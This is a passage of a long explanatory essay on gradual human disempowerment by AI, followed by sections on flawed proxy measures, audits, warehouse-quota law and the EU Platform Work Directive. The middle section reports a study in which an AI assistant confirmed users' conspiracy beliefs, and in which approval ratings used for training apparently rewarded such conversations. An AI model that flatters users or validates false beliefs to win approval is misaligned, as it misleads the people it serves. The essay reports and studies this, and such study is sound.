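The comparison with oil overstates the risk in other respects. An oilfield is in one place and usually belongs to the state, while several companies develop advanced AI and sell it to millions of customers. The United States, where many of those companies are, was a democracy long before it had AI. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil mainly preserves existing dictatorships, Norway is a closer precedent for America than Saudi Arabia is. The evidence from oil is more worrying for China, which is not a democracy.

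In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine are sceptical of relying on laws and institutions alone, because the incentives to undermine them would begin while people were still building them. The harm could range from a slow decline in workers' share of income to a sudden coup. Drago and Laine therefore want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. That would preserve people's bargaining power only until machines could do the work more cheaply without them.

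### People who are looked after anyway

Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and young children, although both groups produce very little. Public pensions alone cost these countries about 8 per cent of GDP on average. So institutions don't serve only the people whose work they need.

Believers in the intelligence curse can reply that pensioners vote, children will become workers, and both have working relatives who would object if the state abandoned them. This is a large concession, because it means that votes and affection matter as well as work. Grant Miller (2008) found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent when American states gave women the vote, as politicians responded by spending more on public health. The women's economic importance hadn't changed, and the children had no more power than before. The children benefited because people who cared about them gained influence.

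People without effective advocates have often done much worse. Willowbrook, a state institution in New York for people with learning disabilities, became so overcrowded and filthy that residents lay naked on the floor. Conditions began to change only after reporters filmed inside in 1972 and parents sued, though the residents were no more productive than before.

So the objection succeeds against the simplest version of the argument. But the dependants in these cases relied on other people who had power. If AI replaced nearly everyone, few productive relatives would be left to speak for the rest. People would have to rely on their votes, their property and whatever concern for them developers had managed to build into AI systems.

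### Living as owners

Many retired people live comfortably on savings. If AI did all the work and people owned the AI, its income would belong to them, and nobody would need a job to have economic influence.

Ownership is very unequal, though. The poorer half of American households own about 1 per cent of the country's shares. A public fund could spread ownership more evenly. Norway's is worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. People have a claim on it through the government they elect, whatever work they do.

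Property rights are also valuable only while someone enforces them. Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin that English landowners before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power also became figureheads. He fears that human owners would become a "useless head of state" for an economy they didn't understand, though he admits that people might keep collecting a small rent forever.

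The landowners' example is less alarming than he suggests. They lost most of their political power over more than a century, but few of them starved, and the Duke of Westminster is still one of the richest people in Britain. Their losses came partly through elections and taxes, as ordinary people gained the vote. This suggests owners are safer when they also have political power, so property may not make up for losing the vote.

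### Sending an AI delegate

Most people never read a planning proposal or answer a government consultation. A loyal AI delegate could read a 900-page proposal, notice that a new road would pass its client's bedroom window, and write the objection. According to The Decoder, Kulveit and colleagues propose such delegates as one remedy. Duvenaud also expects AI advisers to help politicians represent voters better in the short run.

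A delegate would give people better arguments, but it couldn't by itself give them anything to bargain with. Even a brilliant union negotiator gets little for members who can't strike. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that could organise very effective protests, and he expects governments to keep the most capable systems for themselves. If wealthy people could afford better delegates, the gap between them and others might widen.

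Delegates would also need to know what their clients want. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. The risk is smaller when the client already knows her aim, such as opposing the road, than when she is deciding what kind of town she wants to live in.

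### A smaller share of a larger economy

Some critics accept that people would lose influence but deny that this must be bad for them. They point out that aristocrats lost relative power as economies grew, while nearly everyone else gained. People might do well by trading with AI systems that had quite different aims.

Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. People's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI systems' by 5 per cent.

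| Years from now | People's wealth (now = 1) | People's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 19 | 57% |
| 200 | 369 | 16% |

The people in the table lose most of their share but become far richer, on the assumption that they can still buy what they need. Duvenaud imagines a family living happily on an acre of land until other beings come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same acre could support millions of digital minds. The family's wealth would then keep it safe only if the law still protected the family.

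The critics reply that every individual is already hopelessly weak compared with the rest of society and lives safely because of the law. That is true, but the people who enforce the law are also weak as individuals and may need its protection themselves, whereas AI systems might not. Comparing people to chimpanzees, who could never have made a law that kept humans out of their forests, is too pessimistic because people are designing AI, while chimpanzees had no part in designing humans. The critics also argue that AI systems might have interests that deserve respect. If they did, a future in which people had less power could still be good overall, but that wouldn't tell parents what would happen to their children.

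### How far replacement has gone

By late 2026, people were still doing most of the work in rich economies. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.8 per cent of what those businesses produced in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The share was above 60 per cent in 2000, and most of the fall came years before the release of ChatGPT, so the low figure doesn't establish that the intelligence curse has begun. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable firms, among other causes. AI may be adding to the decline, but its effect can't be separated from the others using this figure alone.

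Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a clearer sign in payroll records. In August 2026 they reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This fits what Drago and Laine call *pyramid replacement*, in which firms stop hiring juniors and then automate the jobs above them. However, the August paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the evidence so far is mainly about junior workers.

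The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. But firms can adopt AI without replacing people, and adoption may even give people more control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers, who aren't necessarily disempowered if AI writes all their code. It suggests combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI.

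### Measuring the loss of agency

Researchers have begun looking for more direct measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. They also suggest using the complexity of laws to gauge whether people can understand them. Some laws were incomprehensible long before AI, so any such measure needs a baseline. Duvenaud has mentioned a project to build a *Gradual Disempowerment Index*, which would track how much agency people are losing.

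*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a mathematical index for one person who takes advice from an AI:

Disempowerment at time t = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is how well she could have done at the start without the AI. V(t) is how well she can expect to do at time t, given how she now behaves. E[ ] again means the expected value. Both V(alone) and V(t) measure success by her original goals, so an AI can't improve its score by persuading her to want less.

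Suppose a woman could have grown her savings to 60 by herself. After several years of AI advice she expects 70, so the index is 60 − 70 = −10, which is a gain. But she has forgotten how to invest, and if the advice stopped she could secure only 40. She has lost 20 of what she could secure by herself, and 30 of the 70 she expects depends on good advice. If the AI later served her badly, she would discover how much she depended on it. The index alone does not measure this dependence, so what she could secure by herself is worth tracking too. The paper leaves changes in the person's own goals for later work, so it does not cover value capture.

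Organisations can have the same problem as the woman with the savings. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people. For example, a hospital could switch off its scheduling program for a day and see whether staff can still run the wards. This would be harder to fake than how often staff override the program's recommendations. Boudreaux is also developing *agency audits* of new AI models, according to RAND. He says AI has increased his agency in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations. But he writes down his ideas before asking it for help so that he doesn't just accept whatever it gives him.

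Another approach is to test the AI systems. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) examines whether assistants support users' agency through behaviors such as asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. It found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers. The benchmark measures what the assistant does, which may be a poor guide to how the user's life changes.

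Sharma and colleagues studied more ordinary use, examining 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the lead researchers worked at Anthropic, and Duvenaud was also an author. The team looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or act against their own values. In one severe pattern, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In another, users asked for romantic messages, sent them nearly word for word, and came back for more.

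Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant's 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers found signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of all conversations. They consider this a lower bound, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

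Another AI model did the rating. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

Users gave the potentially disempowering conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Companies train their assistants on this kind of approval as a proxy for helping people, but here it seems to have favored some conversations that could harm them. Ratings fell below average when conversations showed signs that people had acted on the advice and regretted it, but people who had adopted false beliefs still tended to approve. Moderate and severe risks also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

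The study's definition of disempowerment concerns whether someone understands her situation and acts on her own values. Someone could therefore show no disempowerment by this definition while losing her job, her savings and any influence over her government. The study can't test whether institutions neglect people they don't need, but it suggests one reason people might not object to such neglect. A person who asks an AI assistant whether she is being treated fairly, and likes the answer, may never pursue her complaint.

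## What keeps a measure answerable to the people it is meant to serve?

Someone who pursues a complaint needs to reach a person who can change the measure and has a reason to. The right change depends on what has gone wrong. If the bank's clerks rush calls because their bonus depends on speed, the bank can cut the bonus. But that won't change the mind of a supervisor who has come to believe that a fast call is a good call, and the bank may be afraid to cut the bonus while a rival uses a similar one to keep costs down.

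### Smaller rewards and better checks

The multitask model predicts that rewarding one part of a job draws effort from the rest, so a smaller reward should do less harm. Fuhai Hong and colleagues (2018) found some support for this in Chinese factories. They paid workers a bonus for quantity and secretly hired inspectors to check quality. The bonus led workers on a flat salary to produce more, but the quality of their work fell. Among workers who already earned piece rates, any loss of quality was too small to distinguish from chance.

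Removing a reward can do harm too. In 2014 the NHS stopped giving English family doctors financial rewards for 12 kinds of care. Mark Minchin and colleagues (2018) found that recorded care got worse for all 12 and changed little for six that were still rewarded. The share of patients with high blood pressure whose records mentioned lifestyle advice fell by about 62 percentage points in a year. Some doctors probably still gave the advice but stopped recording it, so it is hard to say how much the patients lost.

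The bank could instead add a second measure, such as how many callers ring back within a week. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue that a varied and changing set of proxies is the best protection. They compare such a set to the brain, which has separate circuits for hunger, thirst and mating, and works badly when one goal dominates, as in addiction. They also cite research in which groups solved problems better when members worked alone for a while before combining their answers. Their case rests on analogies like these, and they don't test whether an organisation with more measures does better.

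Adding measures helps less if the bank combines them into one score and bases pay on that score. The *US News* formula for law schools combines several measures, and the schools still rebuilt their admissions around it.

Random audits avoid this problem if nobody's pay depends on them. Suppose the manager has someone ring 20 of each clerk's callers every month and ask whether the problem was solved. If a clerk solves 70 per cent of problems, a sample of 20 will typically be wrong by about 10 percentage points, far too much for ranking clerks. But across 600 clerks she gets 12,000 answers, and the typical error in the overall figure is about 0.4 points. She can therefore find out whether the share of problems solved is falling while calls per hour rise, even though she can't tell which clerks are responsible.

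Audits can also reduce cheating. Benjamin Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He told some of them that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate what each should have cost, and Olken compared this with what the village reported spending. The audits cut the missing money by about eight percentage points, but they led officials to give more of the jobs to relatives, perhaps because auditors would find it harder to object to that.

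Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the firms they audit choose and pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

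### Stopping at enough

A bank can reward clerks for reaching an adequate speed and pay nothing for going faster. A clerk with ten units of effort solves the most problems, 5, when he puts half his effort into speed. If the target requires 6 units, he still solves about 4.9, but if it requires 8, he solves only 4. The scheme therefore works well only if the manager has a rough idea of what speed is adequate, which she can't learn from her call counts.

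A fixed threshold also draws attention to cases close to it, as when English hospitals hurried patients through just before the four-hour target. One way to soften this is to choose at random among everyone who is good enough. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal is sound and potentially transformative, and a lottery picks the winners. When Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants, 63 per cent accepted the lottery for these grants, but only 40 per cent would have accepted it for others. Most also said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, so it doesn't seem to have ended the effort wasted on competing.

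### A say in the measure

Changing the bonus does little if a supervisor no longer thinks about whether problems get solved. The bank could have the call count expire each year unless the clerks and their managers agree to renew it, which would make them ask what the count is for. Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the bank should let them choose rather than just consult them, since only choosing reduced surrogation.

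A little evidence comes from real workplaces. Bart Groen and colleagues (2012) followed maintenance staff at a drinks company who helped design the measures of their own work. The staff then took more initiative to improve that work. The study covered one department and had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

Clerks who choose their own measure may choose one that suits them, and clerks who have come to treat the call count as their goal may choose it again. The callers, whom the measure is meant to serve, have no part in the choice. Inviting them to take part may not be enough. Olken also encouraged villagers to attend meetings where officials accounted for the road money, and on average this had little effect on how much went missing.

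A stronger form of participation gives workers seats on the company's board. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) used a change in German law to study its effects. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on the board that supervises management, while small ones founded later did not. Comparing firms founded before and after the change, they found that the seats had no effect on wages or on the share of income that went to workers. If anything, the firms with worker directors invested more, although opponents had feared that such directors would discourage investment.

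Jäger, Schoefer and Noy (2022) reviewed research from several countries, including studies of other kinds of worker representation. Most effects on workers and firms were zero or small and positive. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little power, since shareholders can outvote directors who hold a third of the seats. Another is that workers in these countries already had other ways to be heard. The research mostly measured wages, jobs, productivity and profits. It gives reason to doubt that a minority of seats would change those outcomes much, but it doesn't show whether worker directors would get a bad target changed.

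### California's rule for warehouses

If only one company slows its pace, it may lose business to faster rivals. A law can prevent this by applying to all of them. The California Legislature's *Warehouse distribution centers* (2021), better known as AB 701, covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state.

AB 701 defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work within a set time that workers can be disciplined for missing. Employers must give workers a written description of each quota and the penalty for missing it. They can't discipline anyone for missing a quota they haven't disclosed, or one that leaves no time for meal and rest breaks or safety rules. Time spent following safety rules counts as productive. A worker who thinks a quota made her miss a break or ignore a safety rule can demand her last 90 days of speed data, and the employer has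 21 days to provide it. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of her first such request that year, the law presumes retaliation until the employer proves otherwise.

California's Assembly Bill 701 limits warehouse quotas without setting a maximum pace. The state's Department of Industrial Relations explains in *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* that employers can use quotas unless a worker would miss the target by taking her breaks and using the toilet. Suppose a picker can handle 300 items an hour and needs 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift for rest breaks and the toilet. She can pick 2,250 items, so a quota of 2,400 would be illegal. If she could pick 400 an hour by straining her back, the same quota would leave time for her breaks, so to challenge it she would have to show that it broke a safety rule.

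In May 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon for $5,901,700 over two warehouses, which 404 Media reports was $100 for each of 59,017 violations. The citations were for failing to give workers their quotas in writing, so they didn't test the limits on pace. Amazon argued that it didn't need a quota system because it evaluated workers against their peers. The commissioner's office replied that the law's definition of a quota covers work people must do at a specified speed to avoid discipline.

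Amazon's argument exposes a difficulty in the law. If a company writes up the slowest 5 per cent of workers each week, it can't tell them in advance how fast they must work to avoid a write-up, because nobody knows that speed until the week is over. But if such rankings didn't count as quotas, any employer could escape the law by replacing its targets with a ranking. Amazon had appealed and was awaiting a hearing when KQED reported on the case in *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*.

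The fine equals less than two hours of Amazon's 2023 profit. Other employers may have responded better. The department made 650 compliance visits, and the commissioner told ABC7 that many of the employers showed "overwhelming compliance", though this does not establish that injuries fell. New York, Oregon and Washington have since passed similar laws, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by moving, but most states still have no such law.

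### Europe's rules for work through apps

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gives people more ways to challenge a decision than AB 701 does. It was written mainly with delivery and ride-hailing apps in mind, although The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that it may cover many other companies. The directive probably doesn't cover an ordinary warehouse.

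Suppose an app's software recommends closing a courier's account because her customer ratings have dropped. By her first working day, the company must have told her which factors the software uses and how much each one counts. A human must decide whether to close the account, and the company must give the courier written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can discuss it with a contact person with the training and authority for the job. If she asks for a review, the company has two weeks to answer in writing. If the decision violated her rights, the company must correct it or compensate her. These protections generally cover self-employed couriers as well as employees.

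The directive also bars platforms from processing data on workers' moods or private conversations, collecting data while workers are off duty, or predicting whether they will join a union. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part. The staff who carry out the evaluation must have the power to override automated decisions, and the platform can't punish them for doing so. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or changing them substantially, and those with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to advise the representatives. Regulators can fine platforms that breach the data-protection rules up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same maximum as under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

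A human decision may add little if the person approves whatever the software recommends. The directive requires platforms to have enough competent staff but doesn't specify how long they must spend on each case. It also has a narrower aim than making measures serve their goals. A platform must change its system if the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, but it can keep using customer ratings that are only a poor guide to good service.

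EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver report summarised in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of it into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take late countries to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a different directive.

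Some countries that are late to implement the directive may end up with stronger laws than it requires. Poland's draft would let its labour inspectorate reclassify self-employed workers as employees. But Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports a warning from Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, that the Czech Republic could use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour law in other sectors. Under its own terms, the directive is not a valid reason to reduce platform workers' existing protection, but that clause may not help workers in other industries. There is not yet any good evidence of how much the rules help, because the national laws in force are few and new.

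### Wellbeing as a national goal

Governments can change their own measures without waiting for a law to bind their rivals. For its 2019 "wellbeing budget", New Zealand's government made ministers explain how new spending would improve people's lives. The budget put NZ$1.9 billion into mental health, but an official inquiry had recommended a large expansion of mental health services the year before, so much of the money might have come anyway. The government also kept its rule on reducing net debt relative to GDP. A minister who neglected wellbeing had to write a better proposal, but a government that borrowed too much would have broken one of its main promises. The next government dropped the wellbeing label from its budgets.

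Wales went further by making wellbeing a legal duty. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act (2015) requires public bodies to work towards seven goals, including health, equality and a resilient environment, and created a commissioner to advise them. The decision the Act is most likely to have changed concerned a planned motorway around Newport, which would have cost well over £1 billion. The commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed the road. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it, although a planning inspector had recommended it.

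Drakeford's main reasons were the cost and the damage to wetlands, and a minister could have given both without the act. Still, the act gave opponents an official advocate, and in 2023 the Welsh government dropped or sent back most of the other road schemes it had reviewed. The act probably influenced some decisions, though nobody can say which would have been different without it. People have had less success using it in court. When campaigners challenged a school closure in 2019, a judge called the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational" and refused to let the case proceed.

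### Pushing back from outside

People can sometimes change what a system does by changing the information it receives, even when no employer or government consults them. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) call tools for doing this *protective optimization technologies*. For example, Uber drivers have switched off their apps together so that the software detects a shortage of drivers and raises fares. Some Instacart customers tipped 22 cents in the app and the rest in cash, after complaints that the company was counting tips towards workers' pay.

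The system has settings, θ, which it chooses to make its own benefit, U, as large as possible given its inputs, x. The people affected look for changed inputs, x′, that are cheap to produce and lead the system to settings that are better for them:

- the system chooses θ′ to maximise U(x′, θ)
- the people affected choose x′ to keep the cost C(x → x′) low and their own benefit B(θ′) high

They don't need the company to cooperate, and they know their own needs better than it does.

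Kulynych and colleagues studied how Leonia, a New Jersey town, could keep the navigation app Waze from sending drivers through its residential streets to avoid a busy highway. The town had tried closing streets to outsiders, but this was illegal. On the researchers' map, crossing Leonia takes about four minutes, so they assumed that Waze would send drivers through the town whenever the highway took longer, which happens when highway traffic moves slower than about 31 miles an hour. They then searched for the smallest set of streets to slow down, for instance with speed bumps or traffic lights. If each chosen street took 25 per cent longer to drive, drivers would stay on the highway until traffic there slowed to 26 miles an hour, and with a 75 per cent increase they would stay until it slowed to 19.

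This was a calculation, and no town tested it. Slower streets would also delay the people who live there, including anyone waiting for an ambulance. Drivers might go through the next town instead, which could then slow its own streets. Towns would be competing to push traffic onto one another, when a regional limit on through traffic might help them all.

The same techniques also work for people with worse motives. In another example, doctors change the codes on insurance claims so that patients can afford treatment, but a dishonest doctor can do the same to get paid more. To whoever runs the system, both look like the gaming that produced Hanoi's tailless rats. Companies can respond by blocking the trick or punishing those who use it. Kulynych and colleagues count this response as a partial success because it exposes the company's power, but that doesn't help a driver who has lost her account.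 These tools are most defensible when people have no other way to object and the tools don't shift the harm onto others.

### Why the simple measure keeps coming back

When the Newport motorway went to a public inquiry, the Welsh government's lawyers argued that the road was consistent with the wellbeing act, and the commissioner disagreed. The act sets seven goals, so both sides could make a case, because a road can bring jobs and destroy wetlands. If the only goal had been lower emissions, officials could have settled the argument with a calculation, but they would have ignored the road's other effects.

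The call centre has the same difficulty. A supervisor who listens to a whole call can judge whether a clerk was right to spend eighteen minutes on a missing payment. But her judgement is hard to compare or check, and hard to pass on to someone who doesn't know the bank's systems, so the bank began counting calls.

An organisation can keep the count and pay for regular checks on whether it still measures what it was meant to. If each follow-up call takes five minutes, the manager's 12,000 calls will take 1,000 hours a month, roughly the work of seven full-time staff, or about 1 per cent of the workforce. None of that work will raise the number of calls handled per hour.
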